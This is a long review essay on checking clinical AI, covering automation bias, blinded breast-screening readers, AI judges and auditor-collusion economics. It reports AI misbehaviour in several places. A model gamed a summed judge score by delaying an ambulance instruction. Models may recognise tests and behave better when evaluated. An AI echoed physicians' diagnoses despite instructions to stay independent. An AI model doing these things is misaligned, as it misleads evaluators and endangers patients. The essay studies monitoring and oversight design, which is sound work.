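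Clinicians may both follow bad advice and ignore good advice because they have trouble telling the two apart. A reviewer who accepts every answer is as accurate as the AI, and one who rejects every answer is as accurate as she would be alone. She improves on both only if she can tell which answers to reject. Sánchez suggests that this is easier for some kinds of output than for others. A radiologist can quickly check a mark on an image by looking at the spot. To check a diagnosis, a physician has to repeat much of the reasoning needed to reach it, and a fluent paragraph gives her little help in finding the flaw. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits a meta-analysis cited by Amoei and colleagues, in which teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably do better than the better of the two alone.

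### Who should answer first

If seeing an answer distorts clinicians' judgment, they could give their own answer first. Amoei and colleagues recommend this for every case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, physicians could consult the AI from the start. In the other, they wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them.

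Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources only, who averaged 75%. The group that got the AI's answer first averaged 85% and the group that got it second averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the parts of the test that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group was ahead by 8.9 points. It was also faster. Excluding the six physicians who had departed from the instructions, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer took 92 seconds longer per case.

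If the goal is to raise average scores, this result is evidence against making clinicians answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so moving towards its answers would usually have improved a clinician's own. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and a physician on 25%. If she adopts every answer it gives, her error rate falls to 10%, but she catches none of its mistakes. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial measures how good the AI was as an adviser and provides little evidence of how well the physicians could check it.

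The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it wasn't doing so, so they checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group. They counted how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers. It happened in 3% when the AI had received only the case and the researchers compared its list with that of a physician from the other group.

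That is 14 cases against one. The analysis wasn't planned in advance and the sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. A physician who pastes in her diagnoses and gets all three back will probably feel reassured, although the AI's agreement is weak evidence that she is right. The clinic would have this problem if it reversed its arrangement and had an AI check decisions its physicians had already made. To get an independent second opinion, it would have to keep the physician's decision out of the AI's input, because telling the AI to ignore it didn't work here.

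### What simulated cases leave out

All these experiments took place away from patients, so they don't show how often reviewers accept wrong answers in practice. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's experiment and on half in Qazi's, far more than any hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors might make reviewers more wary, in which case those who rarely see an error would be easier to mislead. But clinicians may also take more care when someone could be hurt, and nobody was at risk in these experiments. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

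A vignette also supplies the facts. As Everett and colleagues point out, physicians in practice have to take a history, examine the patient and choose tests, and their trial assumed all of that had been done. A physician in a real clinic could telephone the patient with the ulcer and ask whether anything had changed. She could also be missing a letter that she had no reason to suspect existed, which can't happen in a vignette study. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by testing a voice-based AI that made suggestions during the consultation, but the consultations were simulated. And an experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show whether reviewers get better at the work or put less effort into it over a year.

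Evidence from real clinics is scarce. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessments with notes by physicians who hadn't. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result is some evidence of that, but if the chatbot was usually right, its assessments would have resembled the physicians' own conclusions anyway, and the comparison can't isolate the cases where it was wrong.

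### Second readers in breast screening

The best large-scale evidence from practice comes from breast screening, where many countries have two people read every mammogram. The first reader's decision has the same role as the AI's suggestion, and some centres hide it from the second reader while others don't.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres in the CO-OPS trial. A reader who sees something suspicious recommends recalling the woman for further tests. If the two readers disagree, a third reader or a group decides, which is called arbitration. The second reader could not see the first reader's decision for 34% of the women.

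Among women attending their first screen, when the first reader had recommended recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, the second recommended recall about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but not the all-clears. In the eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, readers found fewer cancers when the AI had left them unmarked.

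About 85% of the women whom first readers wanted to recall turned out not to have a screen-detected cancer, so a visible recall was usually a false alarm. Seeing one shifted second readers' decisions by only five percentage points. In Dratsch's experiment, a wrong suggestion was associated with a 37-point fall in accuracy even among the most experienced readers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a recall is only a request for more tests and Dratsch's figure includes the loss of good advice. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that the laboratory results apply to trained readers doing their usual work, who in England read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

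Fewer women were recalled when the second reader was blinded. For a 60-year-old at her first screen, the odds of recall after arbitration were about 8% lower (odds ratio 0.923, 95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986). For a woman of the same age who had attended before, they were about 13% lower (odds ratio 0.871). Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% when the reader was not. The number of cancers found did not clearly change (odds ratio 1.029, credible interval 0.970 to 1.089). If blinding caused the drop in recalls, it spared some healthy women further tests.

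Blinding may not have caused all of the difference. Centres were not randomly assigned to use it, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although first readers had no earlier decision to look at. Centres that used blinding may have had better readers or different patients. Cooper and colleagues got a similar result from the six centres that used both methods, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

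A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper's team discusses, found that blinding *raised* the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and the share of cancers the programme caught from 76% to 83%. The difference probably comes from how the programmes handle disagreements, which are more common when readers are blinded. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, while in England an arbiter could reject the weaker recalls. Whether the extra disagreements help patients therefore depends on who resolves them. If the clinic had its physician write down her view first but let the AI's answer stand whenever they differed, it would gain nothing. Amoei and colleagues would send such cases to a second clinician who has seen neither answer.

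Optional blinding may not be enough. In Scotland, the software hides the first reader's opinion but lets the second reader reveal it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied 83,265 sets of mammograms read under this rule by 11 readers in various pairs. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. The researchers couldn't see which second readers had looked at the first opinion, but a truly blinded reader could not defer to seniority. They found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected, though many pairs had read too few cases for a modest effect to show. But pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to the arbiter, so deference also meant that a third person reviewed fewer cases.

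### Separate readers, shared misses

Blinding stops one reader from influencing another but, as the probability theory implies, it can't make a difficult mammogram easy to read. Both readers can still fail on the same mammogram, and breast screening gives a rough idea of how often they do.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations, each read by two radiologists who couldn't see each other's verdicts. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82 but also raised 530 false alarms, or between six and seven for every extra cancer, compared with just under four per cancer for the first readers. Most of the extra cancers were small or at an early stage, and some might never have caused harm. The study had no comparison group of unblinded readers, so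 it doesn't show how much of the second readers' contribution was due to the blinding.

The same figures can be used to estimate how independent the readers were. A further 162 cancers were found between screening rounds, and six more through a separate check of the technicians' concerns. The first readers had therefore found 616 of 866 known cancers, or 71%, and missed 250. If the second readers, who came from the same team, had been equally good and their misses independent, they would have found about 178 of those 250. They found 82. Some of the 162 were probably invisible at screening or hadn't yet developed. These are the extreme case of inputs that are hard for everybody, and a third radiologist would have missed them too.

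In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) had experts re-examine earlier images from 729 Australian women with cancer, all of which two radiologists had passed as normal. In about a quarter of the women, the experts decided that the cancer had been visible and the radiologists should have acted on it. The better of two AI models detected 83% of these missed cancers and 90% of the rest, and the other model detected 80% and 87%. The missed cancers were harder for the AI too, but it still detected most of them. An AI reader whose output nobody had seen in advance could therefore add a good deal to two human readers, although a hospital would also have to deal with its false alarms.

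*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for diagnosis from written cases. It compared 40,762 sets of possible diagnoses, which physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 cases, with those of five language models for the same cases. The models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. Each model listed five diagnoses, and the right one was missing in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed the right diagnosis, a single physician had named it in 30% to 38% of cases, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%. Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone, even when the physician was the weaker of the two.

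Zöller and colleagues rightly conclude that physicians and models make different kinds of errors, but it is easy to read too much into this. Physicians listed the right diagnosis 51% of the time across all the vignettes, but at most 38% of the time on those a model had missed, as one would expect if some cases are hard for both. Still, physicians differed from the models more than the models differed from one another. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were relatively unlikely to put the same wrong diagnosis first. This helps review, because two different wrong answers produce a disagreement that somebody can investigate.

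But the physicians and models in this study never saw each other's answers, and the researchers combined the lists afterwards with a scoring formula. The result is therefore an estimate of what a hospital could gain from two separate judgments. The experiments with visible answers suggest that the hospital would lose part of that gain if it let one judgment influence the other. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

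### The case for checking each patient

Only a check made before treatment can protect the patient being treated. Even a physician who stops just one dangerous renewal in three prevents harm that a yearly test would measure only after it had happened.

Good evidence also shows that people working with AI on live cases can do better than people alone, despite the risk of automation bias. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screens were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). These results are consistent with the experiments with planted errors, because an AI that is usually right can mislead readers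 on the few cases it gets wrong and still help with enough others to leave patients better off. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer and covered only one AI system in one country, but it is much stronger evidence about practice than a session with 27 radiologists.

The value of a clinician's review also depends on her circumstances. According to Duke Health's *Comment* on their article, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement amounts to meaningful oversight only if she understands the system, has enough time to check its output, is entitled to disagree with it, and can in practice stop or change what happens next. In the clinic, she would have to know that the AI can't see letters from other hospitals. She would also need a few minutes for each record, the right to refuse a renewal without having to answer for the delay, and a way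 to stop the order before the pharmacy fills it.

These are sensible minimum requirements, and a physician who signs hundreds of renewals in an afternoon fails at least one of them. But they may not be sufficient, since Dratsch's radiologists were free to reject any suggestion and still misread most of the mammograms that came with incorrect ones. At least where the purpose is to catch the system's errors, the experiments support adding a fifth condition, that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the system's.

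Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that hospitals can meet such conditions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes his argument that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate each recommendation, especially in poorly funded hospitals. He proposes that regulators test AI systems for use with little supervision and that experts audit random samples afterwards. Something like this already exists for one narrow task. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease with no specialist checking its readings. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it, which met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

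Price's argument is persuasive where the task is narrow, the AI is better than the available reviewers, and the reviewers would see the AI's answer before forming their own. Review then adds cost and perhaps false confidence. The argument is much weaker where the clinician knows something the AI doesn't. For example, a patient may mention at the desk that she has been in hospital, and an audit of random samples would come too late to help her.

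Reviewers may also get worse with time. In another study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their centres introduced AI for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When working without the AI, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in patients or season could account for some of this, and no one has yet shown that the decline lasts. If it does, the person meant to catch the AI's mistakes would slowly become less able to, and the change wouldn't show up in daily figures on agreement. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians override the AI and periodically test them without it, though researchers haven't yet shown that either measure predicts harm to patients.

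## Experiments on AI systems that judge other AI systems

Clinicians can't read everything that clinical AI now writes. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), one vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week. Many teams therefore use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another AI system's output against stated criteria. A judge doesn't get tired, and it can grade every case instead of a sample. But if it tends to be wrong about the same patients as the system it grades, it can miss that system's errors, just as the second physician with the same incomplete record can miss an error that the pharmacist with the hospital's data could catch.

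### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where every question has three wrong options, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

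This measure covers only the questions both models got wrong and doesn't show how common those are, so it differs from the double-fault rate. It still matters for judging, because a judge that reaches the same wrong answer as the system will accept the mistake.

After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. A clinic that chose a judge from a different company would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

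Two very accurate models will agree on most questions however different they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models would. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right on 81% of the questions and make the same mistake on 0.33%, so they would agree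 on 81.33%. If the real models agree on 90%, their CAPA is (0.90 − 0.8133) / (1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Kim and colleagues found the same on their leaderboards. Harder questions don't seem to be the main reason, since Goel and colleagues saw only slightly more overlap on them. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of the overlap, because two excellent models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. These were also multiple-choice tests of models that are now at least a year and a half old. If the trend has continued, the mistakes of today's far more capable models overlap even more, but these tests can't show whether it has.

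### What the overlap does to a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also tried a simple form of AI judging that used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself and underrated models that were more accurate. An invented example shows why. Out of 100 questions, a judge gets 20 wrong and a weaker model gets 40 wrong, including all of the judge's 20. On 12 of those 20, both give the same wrong answer. The weaker model gets credit for its 60 right answers and the 12 shared mistakes, so it scores 72% instead of 60%. If the two swap roles, the stronger model also scores 72%, although it was right on 80%. This is a problem for testing the most capable model available, because every other model is a weaker judge.

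In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Meta Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

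*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) suggests that newer models also favour their own company's models. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, so that a safe reply would usually ask for the missing details or admit uncertainty. Four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, replied to the conversations, and the same four judged all 200 replies. Because some judges are more lenient than others, Afrasyab tested whether they were especially lenient towards their own company's model. There are 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and the p-value of 0.04 implies that the real pairing produced the strongest apparent favouritism of the 24. That is the lowest p-value the test could give, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The preference was about 10 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When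 Afrasyab excluded each judge's ratings of its own company's model, a different model appeared safest.

A panel of judges from several companies would reduce this favouritism but wouldn't remove mistakes that all the judges make. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine, in which panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

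A panel's majority vote can discard information that one of its judges had. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of whether models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients, a panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians about which models had given in. But one physician classified 5.3% of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other classified 10.5% that way, while the panel classified none. One of the three judges had put 7.4% in that category, but the other two outvoted it every time. A hospital that uses a panel should therefore keep each judge's verdict and review the dissents.

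### What clinical judges miss

Some of the clearest evidence on AI judges in clinical settings comes from work on AI scribes, which draft consultation notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. They removed a fact established by the transcript in 298 pairs, and added or altered a fact in the rest. They then measured how often a judge with the transcript scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions, where random guessing would give 50%.

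In practice, a judge sees one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact ones, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. Better wording and repeated votes didn't solve the problem, probably because an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. Fox and colleagues, who run a judge of this kind themselves, got better results when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version still missed most of the notes with omissions, flagging 36.9% of them and 6.2% of the intact notes.

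People don't seem to have this weakness. In another experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. That is a poor rate, but a physician and an AI judge with different weaknesses can still complement each other.

Judges also need to see the evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on runs in which an AI agent had correctly completed a task in a simulated health-record system, and on 416 faulty copies of such runs. Each copy contained one planted error, such as ordering a drug without the laboratory check that should come first. When the judges received only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs with the same final answer no more often. When they also received the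 agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged 7% of the correct runs and were 81 percentage points more likely to flag the faulty copies.

Showing the judges the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them 18 points worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a value from the record. A fluent explanation may mislead a model much as it misleads a physician, though the experiment didn't test why the judges did worse. Judges combined with a rule-based checker detected 97% of the planted errors. That figure probably overstates their performance, because the checker tests for much the same kinds of mistake that Ghafouri planted. But a rule that compares a dose with the record can't repeat a language model's misreading of the record, so pairing a judge with a simple program may provide more independence than pairing it with a second judge.

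The most worrying result comes from the children's medicine evaluation, where judges limited to pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated as unsafe. The same judges had agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, so the form of the question probably mattered a great deal. High overall agreement can hide this kind of failure. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with the clinicians on 95 but misses all five unsafe notes.

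Other judges have done much better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge at the Mayo Clinic agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges with surgical patients. Agreement was at least 84.9% in each of the four categories of outcome, so the total doesn't depend on the easy cases alone. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges gave safety scores that were, on average, almost one level lower than clinicians' scores. Afrasyab's judges accepted 66% to 84% of a sample of replies. One of two independent clinicians accepted 52%, fewer than any of the judges, but the other accepted 70%, which is within their range. Judges are therefore not always lenient, and a clinic can't know which way its own judge errs without testing it on cases with known answers.

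### How the instruction changes the result

A judge's verdict also depends on how its instructions define an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes, using AI searches to propose possible errors and a panel of judges to confirm or reject them. Under its strict instruction, the panel had to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. The researchers then repeated the review for 1,295 of the proposed errors with a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

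| Judge | Instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same model and the same evidence, the new instruction raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%, but neither figure is the true rate. Two clinicians judged that all 13 errors the panel had considered important but rejected were real, which suggests that the strict instruction was too strict. However, they also accepted nearly every other item, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

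Whoever writes the judge's instruction therefore strongly influences whether a product passes. An evaluator that let the clinic's vendor word the instruction would lose much of its managerial independence, even if it ran the judge on its own computers. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the judge's complete configuration before testing and treating the judge as new whenever its underlying model is updated.

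### How selection ends a judge's independence

Many teams use a judge's scores to measure a system, and also to decide which version to release or to train the next one. The system then changes in ways that raise its scores, including some that score well only because the judge makes mistakes.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the notes that contain a false statement but only 10% of those that omit something important. The team behind a scribe tests the judge on notes from the scribe's current version and finds that it catches half of all bad notes. The team then writes a new prompt that makes the notes shorter, with fewer false statements and more omissions. The table shows the results for 1,000 notes, ignoring false alarms and notes with both kinds of error.

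| | Current version | Shorter notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a false statement | 100 | 40 |
| Notes with an omission | 100 | 200 |
| Bad notes in total | 200 | 240 |
| Bad notes the judge catches | 100 | 56 |
| Bad notes the judge passes | 100 | 184 |

The new version produces 20% more bad notes than the old one, but the judge catches 56 instead of 100, so the team concludes that the new version is nearly twice as good and releases it. The judge hasn't changed, but it now misses 77% of bad notes instead of 50%, so the team's earlier test of the judge no longer describes its performance. If the team repeats this with dozens of prompts, it will tend to favour versions whose errors the judge can't detect. The same thing happened in the invented hospital audit, where investigating every disagreement between clinician and model left only the errors they shared.

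Training does this faster, because the judge's scores repeatedly adjust the model itself. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two medical studies in which this seems to have happened. In one, judges using the training criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without those criteria rated its answers as less factually correct. In the other, the score was a sum of separate items, and the model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and make up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate by physicians' criteria than before training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

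Selecting a prompt can cause similar trouble, even without training. Afrasyab's *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving confident answers on too little evidence. According to a summary by Abou Mrad and colleagues, the prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have adopted the prompt for every model.

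### Sealed cases, blinded assessors and random review

Abou Mrad and colleagues would let teams use judges to find promising changes, but they want different evidence for deciding whether a change reaches patients. They propose testing the new version against the current one on sealed cases, which nobody has used during development. The assessors should have had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version, and should not know which system wrote which answer or how the judge scored it. The team should set the criteria for success in advance.

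Sealed cases stop being independent if a team tests 20 versions on them and keeps the best, because the cases have then helped choose that version. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, warn of the same problem with public benchmarks in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*. Developers can improve the score on one set of questions at the expense of everything else. An evaluator therefore needs either a supply of new cases or strict limits on how much it tells the developer after each test.

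The third part of the proposal is for clinicians to review a random sample of the cases the judge passed, without knowing its verdict. This takes little work, and it addresses the main weakness of AI judging, which is that a judge can't refer a problem it hasn't detected. In the invented example, 184 of the 944 notes the judge passes under the new version are bad. A clinician who read 20 of the 944 at random could expect to find about four bad ones. She would find none of the 184 by reading only the notes the judge had flagged.

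In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Grow Therapy, describe how the company checks its AI coach, which has had more than 350,000 conversations with therapy clients. New versions of the coach's prompt must first pass tests graded by an AI judge. Clinicians then review live conversations, most of them selected using automated scores, along with a random sample of unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues report that reviewers noticed the coach was too quick to take clients' side in disputes with other people. The company uses the reviewers' findings to rewrite the prompts and recalibrate the judge. This is a sensible way to improve the product, but it means that somebody else would have to test it independently.

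Clinicians aren't a perfect standard either. Afrasyab discarded one physician's ratings from the prompting study because that physician called 88% of one set of responses unsafe after calling 6% of another set unsafe, and gave nearly identical reasons for most of them. Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their requirements are feasible or beneficial, but the requirements go well beyond usual research practice. They cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, in which 13 studies had no human expert check the judge and the rest used a median of three experts.

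### Checking every scan as it is read

An automated check can be useful without access to the right answer. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which Fang, Larson and colleagues built to monitor commercial software that looks for brain haemorrhages on head scans. Five independent models analyse the same scan as the commercial product, and the monitor measures how closely their results agree with the product's. If agreement is low, the radiologist gets a warning while still reviewing the scan.

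The monitor needs only the product's output, so a hospital can use it even when the software's maker reveals nothing about how the software works. Using a large set of scans, the researchers found that agreement effectively measured each result's uncertainty and could guide what the radiologist did next. They argue that this would reduce her mental workload, because she would no longer have to check every result equally carefully.

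The strongest case for automated checking in real time is that the monitor checks every scan in time to help the patient, without anyone having to label the scans. A run of warnings about one kind of scan could also reveal a pattern.

In an invented example, the product is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans. Forty of these errors are specific to the product, and each of the monitor's five models has only a 2% chance of repeating any one of them. The other ten scans are misleading to everyone, and each model gets them wrong 90% of the time. On the remaining 950 scans, each model is wrong 2% of the time. If the monitor issues a warning whenever at least one model disagrees with the product, it will catch about 44 of the 50 errors and raise about 91 false alarms. The error rate is then 0.7% among scans without a warning, compared with 5% across all scans.

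The six remaining errors are all on the misleading scans, and adding more models that find the same scans difficult would do little to fix them. Shared errors are especially hard to detect here because the question is yes or no, so two models that are both wrong about whether there is a haemorrhage must have given the same answer. The monitor also can't correct for every other problem, such as a poor-quality image. Radiologists might look less carefully at scans without a warning, as the British breast-screening readers did when the AI had marked nothing. To find the six errors, someone has to compare unflagged scans with outside evidence, such as what happened to the patients.

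### Models that can tell they are being tested

Scheduled assessments of AI can also be unreliable because the most capable language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. This isn't always sinister, since people also take more care in an examination, but the evaluator wants to know how the system treats real patients.

An AI that wrongly renews one blood thinner in 200 should make about ten mistakes on the 2,000 made-up requests in the clinic's yearly test. If it recognises 60% of the requests as tests and makes no mistakes on those, the evaluator can expect to find only about four. If it recognises them all, the evaluator will find no mistakes, even with 20,000 requests. Hospitals can also prepare for inspections, which is one reason to make them unannounced. Unannounced tests don't solve the problem with AI, because a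 model may recognise a test from its content, whenever it takes place.

The evaluator can make the test patients more realistic, but it can't be sure they are realistic enough. A better safeguard is to compare the AI's test results with a random sample of real renewals it handled when nobody was testing it. If the AI makes many more mistakes on real requests than on similar made-up ones, the evaluator can't trust the test results. The evaluator would need the hospital's records to tell which real renewals were mistakes.

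## Who chooses and pays the evaluator: economic models and field experiments

Better test cases help only if the evaluator reports what they reveal. Suppose the clinic chooses the outside evaluator, pays its fee and decides every year whether to rehire it. The evaluator finds ten wrong renewals of blood thinners and has to decide whether to report them as a fault in the system or as ten isolated errors. Calling them isolated errors gives it a better chance of being rehired. Economists have modelled this conflict of interest since the 1980s, and field experiments have since tested some of the remedies.

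### A supervisor who can make side deals

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) sets out a model with three levels: a *principal* who wants work done, an *agent* who does it, and a *supervisor* who gathers information about the agent for the principal. In the running example, the agent is a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty pieces to the principal, an owner who can't judge their quality himself.

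If the engineer and the worker can't make deals of their own, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed salary, so that she gains nothing by lying, and dock the worker's pay according to her report. But suppose they can make deals, the owner deducts $50 for each faulty piece, and she finds four. An honest report costs the worker $200. Her salary is the same whatever she writes, so if the worker gives her $100 to report no faults, each is $100 better off. In the most extreme version of the model, where the owner has no other information about quality, side deals make the engineer useless, and he would do better not to employ her.

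Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers, so managers had great trouble learning what went on in the workshops. Similarly, an evaluator might judge a clinic leniently in return for pleasant working relations or the prospect of a job.

The model also suggests that if the principal later sees an outcome that depends on the true quality of the work, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it. For example, a state could withhold part of an evaluator's fee until hospital records show how patients fared at the clinics it passed. The principal can also keep relationships short, because side deals are easier to sustain between people who expect to deal with each other for years. Tirole thought this helped to explain why organisations hire consultants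 and move officials around, though he had little evidence beyond casual observation.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are costly but never collude. They show that the shareholders' best contract may include random external audits.

In a simplified example, the clinic's owners fine its manager $100,000 if their own quality officer reports that he has concealed prescribing errors. If the officer keeps quiet and an external auditor finds the errors, the manager still pays the fine and the officer loses $300,000 in future earnings. If q is the probability that an external audit takes place and finds the errors, the officer's silence saves the manager (1 − q) × $100,000 on average and costs the officer q × $300,000. Some bribe will benefit them both unless the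 cost exceeds the saving, which happens when q is above 25%. The owners can therefore deter collusion without paying for an external audit every year.

If the owners double the manager's fine to $200,000, however, q has to be above 40%, because the manager can now afford a larger bribe. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, too, raising the manager's punishment makes collusion more expensive to prevent. External auditors may also know less about the clinic than the quality officer does. If they find the errors only half the time, owners who keep the original fine have to order an audit more than half the time instead of a quarter.

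All this assumes that external auditors never collude. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) drop that assumption, and also assume that the principal can't commit in advance to auditing. An auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can then be useless, even when the penalties for fraud are very stiff. Using an external auditor is therefore not enough if the organisation can still reward the auditor.

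*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) presents a model in which more frequent audits help the principal only if a colluding auditor can forge evidence, not just hide it. A state could make forgery harder by requiring the clinic's evaluator to deposit the raw results of every test with a third party.
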